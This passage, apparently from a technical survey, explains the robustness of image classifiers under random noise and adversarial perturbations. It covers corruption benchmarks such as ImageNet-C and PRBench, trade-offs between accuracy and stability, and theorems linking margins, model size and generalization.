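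Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for errors of any shape. It implies that if noise causes errors with probability μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a related bound linking a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error on a simple artificial dataset.

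However, the theorem is about the noisy copies and doesn't limit how far the clean input is from an error. Suppose a classifier is right on every input within 5.71 of a clean photograph and wrong on every input farther away. With noise of 0.1 per number, about 1 percent of noisy copies are beyond that distance, so the error rate is 1 percent, as in Ford and colleagues' example. But the error nearest the clean photograph is 5.71 away rather than 0.23. The theorem still holds, because a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean photograph and so only about 0.17 from an error.

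An exception is a network that others had adversarially trained on handwritten digits. It withstood small adversarial changes better than an ordinary network, but under Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel it classified only 78.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues report that the network seems to have learned to threshold each pixel to black or white, which violates the assumption of a flat boundary.

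Even with these exceptions, noise is useful as a quick check on claims of worst-case stability. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken with better attacks, and found that none had improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test would have cast doubt on these defences early, and it takes much less computation than searching for the worst change at every input.

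### How common-corruption benchmarks work

Developers also want to know how corruptions other than Gaussian noise, such as fog or camera motion, affect their classifier. ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, contains 75 altered copies of the ImageNet validation set, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. The types include shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), motion blur, frost on the lens, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each image gets its own random fog pattern because real corruptions vary even at the same severity.

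Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an early image network. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [sum of E(s, c) over the five severities] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error is the average of a network's corruption errors over the 15 types, in percent. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 215/350, or 61 percent.

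A low value can mean just that a network is more accurate on all images, corrupted or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean images. If the clean error rates in the example are 24 and 44 percent, the sums fall to 95 and 130, and the relative corruption error is 73 percent. The network makes 61 percent as many errors in fog as AlexNet does, and its drop in accuracy from clean images to foggy ones is 73 percent as large as AlexNet's.

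The distinction mattered for the networks of the time. ResNet-50, which was larger and newer than AlexNet, had a clean error rate of 23.9 percent, against AlexNet's 43.5, and a mean corruption error of 76.7 percent. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in relative terms. These scores are old, and today's networks differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training data.

Both measures count wrong answers. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, comes closer to measuring the stability of the classifier's label, because it counts changes in the label whether or not the label is right. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways by one pixel at a time. The score is based on how often the label differs between one frame and the next (or between a noisy frame and the clean one).

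Compressing a benchmark's images can change its results. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise and tested it at the highest severity of that noise. It classified about 57 percent of images correctly when they added the noise in memory and 10 percent when they used the published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Researchers should therefore state which version they used when they report a score.

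### Corruptions in the training data and off the list

Hendrycks and Dietterich intend their benchmark to measure how well a network performs on corruptions not seen in training. They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard random cropping, though they acknowledge that cropping overlaps with the sideways shifts in ImageNet-P.

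This rule works when a researcher knows what is in the training set. It is hard to apply to a network trained on a huge collection of web photographs, which surely includes blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Such a network may score well because it has already seen the listed corruptions rather than because it can handle new ones.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the objection that tests like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications because they assume that a model has learned nothing about a corruption even after repeated exposure to it. A developer whose cameras always face the same fog needs a network trained on fog. The score then supports a claim about robustness to fog, but not to corruptions outside the test.

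Success on one corruption does not always carry over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur did not help enough with other types, and training on several types could slightly reduce performance. Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark for small images. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

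| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on Gaussian noise of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions except Gaussian noise, average | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Lowest contrast | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| Heaviest fog | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |

Both special kinds of training improved average performance. But a car that relied on the noise-trained network would perform much worse in heavy fog than one that relied on the ordinary network. The average also gives every type of corruption the same weight, regardless of the weather where the system operates.

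Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, also report that in earlier work, training for one kind of robustness brought only limited or selective gains in the other. They work on machinery safety, where a risk assessment needs a probability of failure, so they measure stability under random corruption and treat adversarial perturbations as mainly a security concern. This is reasonable if nobody is trying to fool the machine and the random corruptions in the test resemble those in the factory.

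### Training for random and for worst-case perturbations

PRBench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares the two training aims on a much larger scale, covering 229 networks, 13 training methods, 10 network designs and 7 image datasets. Some methods train on random perturbations, others on adversarial ones, and a hybrid called AT-PR uses adversarial search to improve probabilistic robustness.

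The table shows results, in percentages, for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The attack is Auto-Attack, a standard set of attacks. The random perturbations are uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per number.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
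| On uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 |

The noise-trained network kept its correct answers under 99.1 percent of small random perturbations, yet Auto-Attack made it misclassify practically every image. This is less surprising given the flat boundary. Changing every number by 0.03, with each sign chosen to push the image towards the boundary, can move it by up to 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66 in that direction. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 per number typically moves it by less than 0.02 in that direction.

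Transfer in the other direction, from adversarial training to random noise, worked much better, and Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". They found the same with Gaussian and Laplace noise. At a noise setting of 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise scored 70.5 percent under Gaussian noise, and the adversarially trained network scored 91.5 percent. Geometry may again explain the difference. Moving a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 away from the input cuts the flip rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 from 1 percent to 3 in 10 million. Training on random noise does little to move the boundary that far, because flips are already rare at 0.23.

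"For free" needs a qualification, though. PRBench computes probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean, while accuracy under attack counts all test images. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, and the probabilistic score leaves those lost images out. Multiplying that score by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that a network gets right under random noise:

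| Training | Right under noise of up to 0.03 | Right under noise of up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Under weak noise, the adversarially trained network is less accurate than both the ordinary network and the noise-trained one. It becomes more accurate than the noise-trained network only when the noise is well above 0.03, the size used in training. A network trained on stronger noise might do better at those levels.

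Training on noise took 3 seconds per pass through the data, adversarial training took 30, and the hybrid took 160. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random perturbations. Their results support this when the noise is strong or an attack is possible. But for a sensor with weak, well-understood noise and no adversary, training on noise gives more correct answers.

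PRBench also shows how much a measured worst-case score depends on the attack. A network trained on the most harmful of several random perturbations classified 33 percent of images correctly under projected gradient descent with 20 steps, but none under a stronger attack.

Studies differ on whether training on noise makes a classifier harder to attack. Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly changed the share of images that an attack could flip, and that strong training noise reduced accuracy. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Sutton and colleagues allowed attacks to change an image by a length of up to 5, so moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.3 to 0.6 would raise Ford and colleagues' average but leave Sutton and colleagues' score unchanged.

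## Whether one classifier can be both accurate and stable

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training cost a network 11 points of clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether such losses come from the training methods or from the classification problems themselves. The argument that accuracy and stability are compatible has four premises:

1. Inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart.
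2. No change smaller than r alters an input's true label.
3. The chosen type of network can represent a classifier that is accurate and stable up to r.
4. Training finds such a classifier.

### Classes that lie apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) constructs an accurate and stable classifier, assuming only that different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If a perturbation moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

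Suppose that bad mangoes have a softness between 0 and 0.4 and good ones between 0.6 and 1. The gap is 0.2, so r, which is half the gap, is 0.1. If a measurement error moves a bad mango from 0.4 to 0.49, the classifier still labels it bad, because it is 0.09 from the nearest bad softness and 0.11 from the nearest good one. But an error of 0.1 can move both a bad mango at 0.4 and a good one at 0.6 to 0.5, and no classifier can then label both correctly. The guarantee therefore covers only errors smaller than r.

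The construction uses every possible member of each class, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier uses only its training examples. If the shopper had tried only one bad mango, at 0.1, and one good one, at 0.6, her nearest-neighbour boundary would be at 0.35 and she would misjudge the bad mangoes between 0.35 and 0.4. The construction therefore proves that a good classifier exists, but a developer would already need to know the classes to build it.

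Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a restricted version of ImageNet. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Usual attack radius | Separation needed (twice the radius) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
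|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. Otherwise, every collection has more separation than it needs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers only the images in the collections, not every image a system could meet. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because two photographs count as far apart if they differ strongly in just one of thousands of values.

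Siedel and colleagues use class separation to decide how much noise a test should contain. They halve the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, call the result ε_min, and add uniform random noise of up to ε_min to the test inputs. Their score, minimal separation corruption robustness, is

MSCR = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy.

For CIFAR-10, ε_min is 0.106, or 27 brightness levels out of 255. A network with 95 percent accuracy on clean images and 76 percent on noisy ones would score −0.2, a net loss of a fifth of its correct answers. Siedel and colleagues regard the whole loss as avoidable in principle, because noise of this size cannot make images from different classes overlap. But the closest pair of images from different classes sets the noise level for the whole dataset. In SVHN, the duplicated image with two labels would set it to zero.

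They also found that training on weak noise can slightly raise clean accuracy, and that noise of up to 0.01 worked best on CIFAR-10. They take this as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable for random corruption. But the amount of noise matters. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on noise of up to 0.03 lost 0.7 points.

If the classes touch, perfect stability is impossible. Suppose that all degrees of softness are equally common and mangoes turn from bad to good at exactly 0.5. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is always right, but its robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.01 is 98 percent, and no other classifier can do better. This is a limit on stability but not a trade-off, because the same boundary gives the best accuracy and the best robust accuracy. A trade-off occurs only when the classes overlap so that the most accurate boundary differs from the most stable one.

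### Changes that alter the true label

Stability is only desirable while the true label stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study classifiers that are too stable, meaning they keep the same answer even when a small change to the input changes its true class.

Researchers altered MNIST digits so that people would read a different digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. An automated method moved each digit towards the most similar image of another class, and one of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.4, 37 percent of the automated alterations and 88 percent of the handmade ones succeeded.

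Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network that provably gives the correct label for at least 87 percent of the test images under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automated alterations, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the people on only 63 percent. On the handmade ones, it agreed with them on 12 percent. The proof is valid, but robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even when people now see a different digit.

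When people relabelled digits that had been altered by up to 0.3, a network with ordinary training agreed with their labels on 33 percent of the digits, while a network adversarially trained for changes of that size agreed on none.

These digits also show that distances between the images in a collection are a poor guide to the labels of nearby images outside it. MNIST images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so a radius of 0.3 easily passes Yang and colleagues' test. Yet 21 percent of the automated alterations within that radius changed what people saw. Measuring distances within the collection cannot detect these altered digits because they are not in it.

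A smaller radius avoids this error but leaves harmless changes uncovered. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each a change of Euclidean length 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that nobody would notice. A classifier that is stable to every change of length 19 labels the pineapple a goldfinch, and a guarantee with a smaller radius doesn't cover the noise. A distance that always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would solve the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would never be wrong.

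For CIFAR-10, the usual radius of 8/255 is probably safe. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which deliberately chosen changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. Siedel and colleagues use a slightly higher noise level, 27/255. This matters little for their metric, because random noise rarely turns one object into another, but 27/255 would be a poor radius for worst-case stability.

### What networks can represent

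Liu and Hansen prove two theorems about the existence of stable networks. Let f be the function that assigns each input in a set M its true label, where each input consists of d numbers and there are q classes. Let M_ε be the set of points in M that lie more than ε from any point with a different label, counting points outside M as having a label of their own. The nonlinear function between the network's layers must be continuous and non-polynomial, with a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point.

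The first theorem applies to any non-constant f and any closed and bounded set K of inputs. For every ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose label equals f(x) at every point of M_ε inside K, so within K it can be wrong only in a strip of width ε along the boundaries. There is also a deep network with this property and at most d + q + 2 units per layer.

The proof uses Liu and Hansen's margin-based score function, which is zero for every class but the correct one. This function is continuous, so some network approximates it to within ε/2. At any point of M_ε, the network then scores the correct class above ε/2 and every other class below ε/2. The network is also nearly as stable as the true function. For example, if the true label is constant within 0.3 of an input and ε = 0.01, the network gives the correct label everywhere within 0.29 of that input, as long as K contains that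 region.

The second theorem also covers functions with very irregular boundaries. It requires M to be closed and bounded and f to be measurable, which any function of practical interest is. It measures class stability as an integral over M and ignores differently labelled points that together have no volume, such as the two isolated points in the sign classifier that mislabels 0.5 and −0.5. Pick any finite list of inputs with margins above zero in this sense, and any ε₁ and ε₂ above zero. Then there is a network with one hidden layer that

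- has a class stability of at least that of f minus ε₁,
- agrees with f on every input in the list, and
- disagrees with f only on a set of volume less than ε₂.

Even with an exceptional set of very small volume, a network could be wrong almost everywhere within 0.5 of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of less than 10^−4390, so the set of these errors would have a volume below 10^−4385. Choosing a smaller ε₂ helps if the inputs have a probability density, because the probability of the exceptional set then shrinks with its volume. If real photographs occupy a thin surface with no volume, the bound on volume doesn't limit how many of them the network gets wrong. The first theorem avoids this problem because it guarantees the right answer at every point outside the strip.

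Neither theorem limits the size of the network, and Liu and Hansen leave open how anyone would compute it.

### What training can find

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that training can be bound to produce unstable networks although stable ones exist. Their theorem is about ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers by zero between layers, with a fixed number of layers and units. It applies to an infinite family of two-class problems whose inputs have at least two coordinates between 0 and 1. For each problem and each ε > 0, there are infinitely many distributions of inputs for which the theorem holds, provided that the training and test examples together number at least

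C × max{ p⁻³, q^(3/2) × [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2) }.

Here N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, C is a constant, p is a small probability and q is a whole number (no longer the number of classes). With probability above 1 − p, three things are then true:

- Some network of the fixed size gets every training and test example right.
- For every network of that size, a single change smaller than ε, to at most two coordinates, produces wrong outputs at q or more of the examples.
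- A network of a different size is right at every example and everywhere within a small radius of it.

In the proof, the examples lie along a line and their labels alternate. A second coordinate equals a tiny number δ for one class and 0 for the other, so a small network can use it to classify every example correctly. But an adversary can remove this difference with a change of size δ. The network then has to classify the examples by their position on the line, and its size limits how often its score can change direction. With one hidden layer of 9 units, the score along the line has at most 10 straight pieces. If there are 300 examples, at least one piece covers 30 or more in a row. A straight line crosses the threshold between the classes at most once, so the network gets at least 14 of those 30 wrong.

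Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training can remove the instability while the network's dimensions stay fixed. This is correct for the problems in their theorem, because no network of that size is both accurate and stable, so no training algorithm could produce one. The result is compatible with Liu and Hansen's theorems, in which the network can be as wide or as deep as necessary.

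The theorem's conditions also limit how well it applies to photographs. With q = 1 and ignoring C, it requires about 135 million examples for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and more than 10^40 for one with ten such layers. The classes in the construction also get closer and closer together. With 50,000 training examples, at most 50,000 test examples, and p = 0.05, the stable alternative is guaranteed to be stable only within a radius of about 10^−24, again ignoring C. By comparison, images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 apart.

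When the classes do lie apart, training seems to fail instead because accuracy under attack does not carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93 percent of the training images under attack but only 44 percent of the test images. It was evidently large enough to be accurate and stable on the images it had trained on. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues also combined dropout, which switches off random units during training, with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Adding dropout raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 percent and barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 84.5 to 84.7 percent.

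### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that a trade-off between accuracy and stability can be a property of the data, so no network or training method could remove it. In their example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each of many weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

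With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51 percent of the time. The average of the features is 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.9 percent of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1 percent. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

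Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against such an adversary. A classifier with 96 percent accuracy therefore has at most 76 percent robust accuracy, and one with 99 percent accuracy has at most 19 percent.

The attack changes the weak features so that they indicate the other class. An attacked input with a correct reliable feature then looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class with a wrong one. Ordinary inputs with a wrong reliable feature make up 5 percent of the data, so a classifier with 99 percent accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It has to classify the other four fifths by their weak features, even though the reliable feature indicates the other class. It does the same with the attacked inputs and gets them wrong, because their weak features are misleading.

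Yang and colleagues reply that this example does not meet the premise that the classes are separated. Gaussian noise can take any value and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, so any input could come from either class. They add that the theorem requires perturbations as large as the distance between the class averages, while the usual attack radii are far smaller than the separations they measured.

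The reply correctly identifies the premise, but its measurements do not show that photographs differ from Tsipras and colleagues' example. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from the example's distribution, it is practically certain that no two lie within 3 of each other, because some of the 10,000 noisy features nearly always differ by more than that. Stability to changes of 0.06 needs a separation of only 0.12, so a classifier that had memorised the sample could be perfectly accurate and stable on it. The trade-off would remain on new inputs. The benchmark images therefore do not force a trade-off, but whether photographs in general do is still open.

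People recognise objects well and small changes to pixels rarely fool them, which may suggest that one classifier can be both accurate and stable. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network that stops using those features will lose some accuracy.

### The measured cost

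*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives the adversarially trained networks' average clean accuracy and how many percentage points lower it is, on average, than that of the ordinary networks.

| Images and attack size | Networks | Clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
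|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and sometimes far more training data. About half of the comparisons in that column use a similar design because no figure has been published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel also finds that the gap to the best ordinary networks has narrowed over the years. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison has 75.3 percent accuracy under attack and 93.6 percent on clean images, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary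 network.

How much accuracy a classifier loses depends on how much stability the developer wants. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for a method that trains on clean images and several perturbation sizes together. With a large network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.2 percent on clean images, and 89.0, 69.4 and 48.3 percent at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Giving clean images more weight in training raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. With a smaller network, the same change raised both, so that network had not yet reached the point where improving one meant lowering the other.

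Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training seems to bring no gain in robustness. In CIFAR-10, they identified training images that a network classified correctly but that lay so near the decision boundary that an attack a tenth of the usual size could flip the prediction. Changing how strongly adversarial training perturbed these images affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. Weaker perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust. Their training method perturbs the images near the boundary less and adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions. They report gains in both accuracy and robustness over four standard methods and 14 more recent ones.

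## Whether stable classifiers overfit less

To fit a mislabelled example, a classifier has to give the wrong label to a small region around it, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did with the mango at 0.75. Inputs in and near such a region have small margins. A classifier with large margins can have fewer of these regions, so one might expect stability to limit overfitting.

The claim that stable classifiers overfit less could mean that they have a smaller gap between training error and true risk, or that they make fewer mistakes on new data. A small gap does not imply few mistakes. If half of all mangoes are bad, a classifier that calls every mango good will misclassify roughly half of the training mangoes and half of the new ones, so it has almost no gap.

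### A bound based on cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, which appeared in a journal in 2012, proved a bound on the gap. They divide the set of all possible labelled examples into K cells without looking at the training data. Their condition is that any possible example in the same cell as a training example has nearly the same loss, with a difference of at most ε. If the n training examples come independently from one distribution and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

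|average loss on new data − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The two terms bound two sources of error. Within a cell, the loss on a new example can differ from the training loss by up to ε. The share of training examples in a cell can also differ from the cell's true probability, and the square root bounds the sum of these differences over all cells. The square root grows with K because more cells leave fewer examples in each.

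Large margins satisfy the condition with ε = 0. Suppose every training input is at least γ from the decision boundary, and each cell is narrower than γ and contains only one true label. Then the classifier gives the same answer throughout any cell that contains a training example, so it is either right or wrong about every input in that cell. Suppose again that bad mangoes have a softness of up to 0.4 and good ones of at least 0.6, with the classifier's boundary at 0.5. Ten intervals of width 0.1 and two labels make 20 cells. With 10,000 training mangoes, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points with 95 percent probability.

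The bound is useless for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and splitting the range of each pixel into a dark half and a light half gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. With only 60,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is more than 10^115, although a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if K is below about 43,000, which, with ten labels, allows only 12 of the 784 pixels to be split.

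Even with 2^784 cells, each cell is too large for the condition to be reasonable. Two digits in the same cell can differ by up to half the brightness range in every pixel, and Tramèr and colleagues turned many digits into other digits with changes of 0.3 or 0.4. Smaller cells would make the condition easier to meet but would increase K. Two digits rarely share a cell, because they must have the same pattern of dark and light pixels, so most new digits fall into cells without a training example, where the condition does not apply.

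Xu and Mannor also work out ε for neural networks. Suppose a network has ten layers, the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 2, and the nonlinear functions never magnify a difference. With cells of width γ, ε is 2^10 × γ. Keeping ε below 0.1 requires cells narrower than 0.0001, which means more than 10^3,100 cells. The number of units per layer does not affect this calculation.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) lists many uses of the theorem, from support vector machines to facial recognition. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) describes a later improvement that leaves the role of ε unchanged. It also states that a model can do well on new data even if its training algorithm does not meet the condition.

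That is consistent with another of Xu and Mannor's theorems, despite an apparent conflict. By this theorem, an algorithm's gap vanishes with more data if and only if the algorithm is "weakly robust", meaning that for nearly all test sets that could arise, the average loss ends up no higher than the training loss as the sets grow. This definition involves no distance between inputs, and even the support vector machine whose label flipped with every change of 0.001 in softness is weakly robust, so a small gap does not require input stability.

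### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) studies how large a model must be to fit noisy labels with a smooth function. The model outputs a number rather than a class, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the Lipschitz constant L measures smoothness.

The argument starts from the fact that smooth functions are nearly constant in high dimension. A distribution of inputs with d numbers each satisfies isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L,

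P[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. For example, if the d numbers are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/d, the inputs have a length of about 1 and c = 1. With d = 784 and L = 1, the probability that f is 0.5 or more away from its average is below 10^−42. With L = 10 the bound is 0.75, which leaves the function free to vary. The reason is the same as for random noise near a flat boundary: random inputs differ from each other a little in each of 784 directions, and a smooth function cannot respond strongly to all of them.

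Suppose the labels are coin flips, either 1 or −1. To fit them, f has to equal 1 at about half of the training inputs and −1 at the others. But f is nearly always close to its average, so at least one of these two values must be rare. Leaving out constants, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most exp(−d/L²). To fit all the labels, f would have to take it at about n/2 independent inputs, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

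That is the probability for one function, but training can choose among many. A model with p parameters of limited size can produce roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability that at least one of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

Real labels are part signal and part noise. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the average squared error that would remain even if the model predicted the average label for every input. Bubeck and Sellke prove that a function whose training error is below σ² by some amount ε must be correlated with the noise, so the same counting argument applies. With high probability, every such function satisfies

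L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p), apart from constants and logarithms.

With p = n, which is roughly the minimum needed to fit n labels, L has to be of order √d, which is 28 for MNIST. With p = nd, L can be about 1. Bubeck and Sellke call this trade-off the law of robustness.

The law applies only when the labels are noisy. If there is a gap in softness between bad mangoes and good ones, a straight line with two parameters can separate any number of correctly labelled mangoes without getting steeper. The law also doesn't apply to a model that stops training once its error reaches the noise level. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law, unless the large one is exponentially large.

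Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough. They add up smooth bumps, one centered at each training input, with height equal to that input's label. Random inputs in high dimension are nearly always at least 1 apart, so a bump of radius 1 does not affect the value at any other training input. The sum fits any labels exactly, has a bounded Lipschitz constant and needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the inputs and labels.

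This function also shows that a function can be large enough, smooth, and perfect on the training data, yet useless on new data. A new input from the same distribution is nearly always at least 1 away from every training input too, so the function returns 0 for it, whatever the training labels were.

### The law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant of a label function is infinite, so von Berg and colleagues replace it with class stability S(f), the average input margin. Let F be a finite set of classifiers with two classes, |F| their number, and R* the lowest true risk among them. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in F with a training error of at most R* − ε satisfies

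S(f) < max{ (3B/ε) √(c ln|F| / (nd)), √((8c/d) ln(6B/ε)) },

where B is a constant whose value they do not give. Here ln|F| takes the place of the number of parameters. For instance, a network with p weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) versions, so ln|F| is at most about 22p. If p is close to n, the bound on S(f) shrinks like 1/√d, and a classifier can fit the noise and have a large average margin only if p is of order nd.

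The result has several conditions:

- The inputs come from a bounded, connected region, and their distribution satisfies isoperimetry.
- ln|F| is at least n.
- For each classifier, the region with label 1 includes its own boundary.
- R* is at least ε, so even the best classifier in F makes errors, because of label noise or because F contains no better one.
- The training set is large enough that B/√n < ε/3 and √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) < ε/2.

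Class stability is not enough for networks with continuous weights, which form an infinite set. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score w × tanh(x), whose sign decides the label. Its only boundary is at x = 0, so most inputs have large margins. But changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 flips the label of every input except 0. They therefore prove a similar law for infinite sets using the average absolute score divided by the score function's Lipschitz constant, which is never larger than the class stability.

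Isoperimetry itself limits margins, which makes the law weaker than it looks. For the earlier Gaussian inputs of length about 1, with d = 784, a balanced classifier (one that gives each label to half of the inputs) has a class stability of at most 0.028, which a flat boundary through the centre achieves. With ε = 0.1, B = 1 and ln|F| = n, the law only requires a class stability below 1.07, so every balanced classifier satisfies it, whatever the size of the network. The law is more informative if the inputs form several separate clouds, since a classifier can then give each cloud its own label and still have large margins. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures.

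The theorem behind the law also limits the gap between training error and true risk. If all classifiers in a set have a class stability of at least S, the main term of the bound is proportional to

(√c / S) × √(ln|F| / (nd)).

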